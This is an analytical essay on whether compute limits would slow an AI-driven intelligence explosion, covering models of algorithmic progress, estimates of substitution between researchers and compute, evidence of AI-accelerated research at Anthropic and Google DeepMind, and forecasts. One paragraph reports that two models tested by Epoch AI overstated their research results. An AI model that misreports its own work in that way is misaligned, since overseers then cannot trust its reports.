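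An acceleration could also be real but brief. Suppose training depends on two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process a thousand times more efficient would only about halve the total compute needed. A program that runs at 50 percent of a chip's theoretical speed can at best become twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues call such brief accelerations growth spurts and consider them likely, because AI will be better at some parts of research than others.

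*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a different model and also finds the question open. Capability means the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency means how much research it does with a given amount of compute. Improving only capability spreads the same compute over more tasks, while improving only efficiency leaves progress limited by the tasks that still need people. For the acceleration to continue with fixed compute and staff, the returns on both must exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for capability but only 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

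The acceleration sustained itself in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations. That share ranged from zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency improvements to 85 percent in the fifth with the fastest. The model includes only the compute that runs AI researchers, so it cannot show whether a shortage of compute for training or experiments would stop them. Including such shortages would lower the 49 percent, while letting chips keep improving, as they would after convergence, would raise it.

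### Algorithms that pay off only at large scale

A shortage of training compute matters more if the best algorithms need large training runs to show their advantage. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions produced past gains. They started with an estimate from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

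The researchers trained small language models, removed one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same performance. Most improvements individually saved less than half the compute. Together, the improvements they tested made a small model 7.9 times more efficient than one built with an LSTM, the leading design before 2017. Adding published estimates for improvements they couldn't test brought the total gain to about 76-fold, far below 22,000-fold.

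They then trained models of different sizes and found that the gains grew with scale. To match a weak LSTM, a transformer needed about an eighth as much compute, but to match a stronger one it needed only a twenty-ninth. Extending the trend to the training runs of 2023 gave a total gain of 3,360-fold:

| Source of the gain | Gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with transformers | 352-fold |
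| Better balance between model size and amount of training data | 3.7-fold |
| Improvements that help equally at every scale | 2.6-fold |

The first two account for 88 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and both grow with compute.

Part of what forecasters count as algorithmic progress may therefore come from spending more on compute. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if training compute grows 4.1 times a year, a modern transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows about 63 percent a year, even if nobody changes the transformer. If the same relationship held when compute growth fell to 1.5 times a year, the advantage would grow only about 15 percent a year. The transformer's advantage over others of the same kind wouldn't grow at all.

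A compute limit could also make new algorithms harder to discover. An idea that would save 90 percent of the cost of a very large run might look useless in a small test, and researchers who can't afford the large run may never learn that it works. Automated researchers would face the same problem, however many there were.

The 3,360-fold figure is weakly supported because it depends on a very long extrapolation from experiments whose largest model had 29 million parameters. The study also stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning, which has become a large part of training. *Algorithmic progress in language models* tested for gains that grow with scale and judged them negligible. But its estimate comes from published models, and newer models also tend to be larger, which makes it hard to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more compute. The small-scale experiments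 separate these effects better, but it is uncertain whether their results hold for frontier models.

Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress favoured large scales and give an extreme example of what this could mean. Let *A* be the quality of algorithms and *T* training compute, and let

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Better algorithms raise capability only until *A* equals *T*. If compute then stops growing, capability stays at *T*² no matter how many discoveries AI makes. If compute grows slowly, capability can grow no faster than *T*².

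But companies may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were expecting larger runs. If compute became scarce, they would have more reason to improve small runs, as university researchers already do. Automated research might then still speed up progress by looking for those improvements instead. This seems plausible, but nobody has yet shown that small runs can be improved enough to replace large ones.

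### Whether more researchers can make up for fewer experiments

Even algorithms that work at every scale need testing. If many automated researchers can plan experiments more carefully and run fewer of them, limited compute is a small problem. If every idea needs its own test that uses a lot of compute, most of them will be waiting for chips.

Economists measure how easily researchers can replace compute by the elasticity of substitution between the two. If it is above 1, more researchers can make up for a fixed amount of compute. If it is below 1, compute sets an upper limit on research effort. For example, suppose researchers and compute start equally important, compute stays fixed, and the number of researchers grows a hundredfold. Research effort rises about 35-fold if the elasticity is 2.58, but less than twofold if it is 0.5.

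In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity from what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek spent on staff and compute between 2014 and 2024, and got two opposite results.

Their main calculation treats all compute as interchangeable. As compute became much cheaper relative to wages, the companies bought much more of it per researcher. This gives an estimated elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which suggests that compute and researchers can easily replace each other.

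An alternative calculation uses the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its leading models. Those models grew so fast that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even as each computing operation became cheaper. The estimated elasticity of substitution between researchers and experiments was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that additional researchers achieve nothing without additional experiments.

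The data are not enough to show which of these results is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year. The researchers had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that it could make the alternative estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI's later estimate for OpenAI suggests that much more compute went to other research than to final training runs. The main estimate also has a problem, because it changed when the researchers controlled for training compute, which should not have happened if the model were right.

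The pessimistic result also implies that research could continue at roughly its old pace under a spending limit. If progress depends on the number of experiments run at close to the size of the leading models, slower growth in compute need not reduce that number, because the leading models would grow more slowly too. But automated researchers could not speed research up, and it would have to go about twice as fast to replace the lost growth in compute.

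### Conflicting evidence from Anthropic and Google DeepMind

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best evidence that AI can already double the pace of AI progress. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up in Anthropic's progress were 1.3 or 3.

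Training compute was still growing during this period, so the assessment shows only that AI can add to the effect of more compute, which is easier than replacing it. Lorica reports that METR's team found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but a spending limit would probably come later than that.

The next table shows how a speed-up from automated research would affect AI progress if compute growth then fell from 5x to 1.5x a year. It assumes that capability rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute and that the whole speed-up comes from algorithms. The last two columns compare the pace of progress after compute growth slows with the pace before AI began to help with research.

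| Speed-up before the slowdown | Algorithmic progress needed to explain it | Later pace if algorithms keep improving as fast | Later pace if they slow in proportion to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 times a year | 56% | 25% |
| 1.4 times | 9 times a year | 96% | 35% |
| 2 times | 45 times a year | 156% | 50% |

METR estimates a speed-up of 1.4 times when it includes other developers' models. That could replace nearly all the lost growth in compute if algorithms kept improving at the same rate. If their improvement slowed in proportion to compute, even a twofold speed-up would leave progress at half its earlier pace. The 45-fold figure looks too high to reflect algorithmic progress alone. Some of the rise in scores probably came from training aimed at the kinds of tasks in the benchmarks, and Bot Mutiny reports that these benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

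Anthropic redacted evidence including estimates of algorithmic progress, several intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. The public report therefore lacks the rate of algorithmic progress, on which both Tadepalli's result and the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues depend. The redacted evidence might not settle the question, because METR found that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

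Earlier in the year, Anthropic's models had also improved quickly for reasons other than AI assistance. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company crediting human research for the unusually large advance of its Mythos Preview model and saying AI had given no significant help. METR also thought other factors had influenced the acceleration in late 2025. The estimate that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration is therefore a judgement about a fairly short period.

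Anthropic's public estimate was slightly lower than METR's. Its August risk report said that AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version and considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that models from July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

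Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above that trend, which the company attributed to more compute and investment in its organisation.

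The following month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, gave a different account. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reported that he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains. AI may have become more useful within those weeks, or he may have meant something broader than the index measures. The October report seems the better evidence, because it contains measurements, while Kavukcuoglu gave a general explanation in an interview.

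Tests of what AI can invent without people show a larger gap. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) asked two models to find a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Each could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better but already knew of the method, so their results are weak evidence of AI's ability to invent.

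Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar pattern in AI agents' attempts to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but found few more after spending a few thousand dollars. People kept finding improvements, at a cost of about $2,500 for each 1 percent increase in speed. If this also holds for large models, companies could not buy algorithmic progress just by running more agents.

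The tests don't contradict METR's finding, because a company can work much faster when AI writes code and runs experiments while people choose what to try. Bot Mutiny reports that AI at Anthropic could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers saw early signs that this might change. A lasting replacement for growth in compute probably requires AI to find important new methods, and the evidence is weakest for that ability.

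### Forecasts of automated research

Experts have underestimated the recent acceleration. In an August 2025 study cited by Cunningham and colleagues, experts gave a median 20 percent chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029, and skilled forecasters gave 8 percent. About a year later, METR found that progress at Anthropic was already twice as fast. In May 2026, Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028.

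The AI Futures Project, the research group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, expects this even sooner. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), every author thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

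If AI spending grows 50 to 100 percent a year, it will reach 5 percent of world output between 2029 and 2031. Under the AI Futures Project's forecast, automated research would begin two to four years before then, while companies could still buy much more compute each year. This would give AI researchers time to find better algorithms before the slowdown, and their success might persuade investors to pay for more chips.

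But the group bases its forecast mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research, so the forecast adds little independent support to that estimate. Even if AI could replace the best researchers in 2027, research might not keep accelerating on its own. If experiments are as hard to replace as the pessimistic estimate by Whitfill and Wu implies, millions of excellent automated researchers would still be limited by having to share the same chips.

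The researcher Ege Erdil expects a much longer wait. In a November debate published by Dwarkesh Patel as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. These are different events, but treating them as one implies a chance of about 10 percent a year until 2029 and 4 percent a year from then until 2040. Cotra's and Nesov's yearly chances also fall once spending stops growing quickly, although Erdil may have other reasons for the lower chance after 2029.

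If Erdil's median is right, a spending limit would affect most of the remaining wait. If growth in training compute slows to 1.5 times a year in 2030, training compute would grow about 58-fold by 2040, an increase that now takes two and a half years. Almost all the other progress in that decade would have to come from better algorithms.
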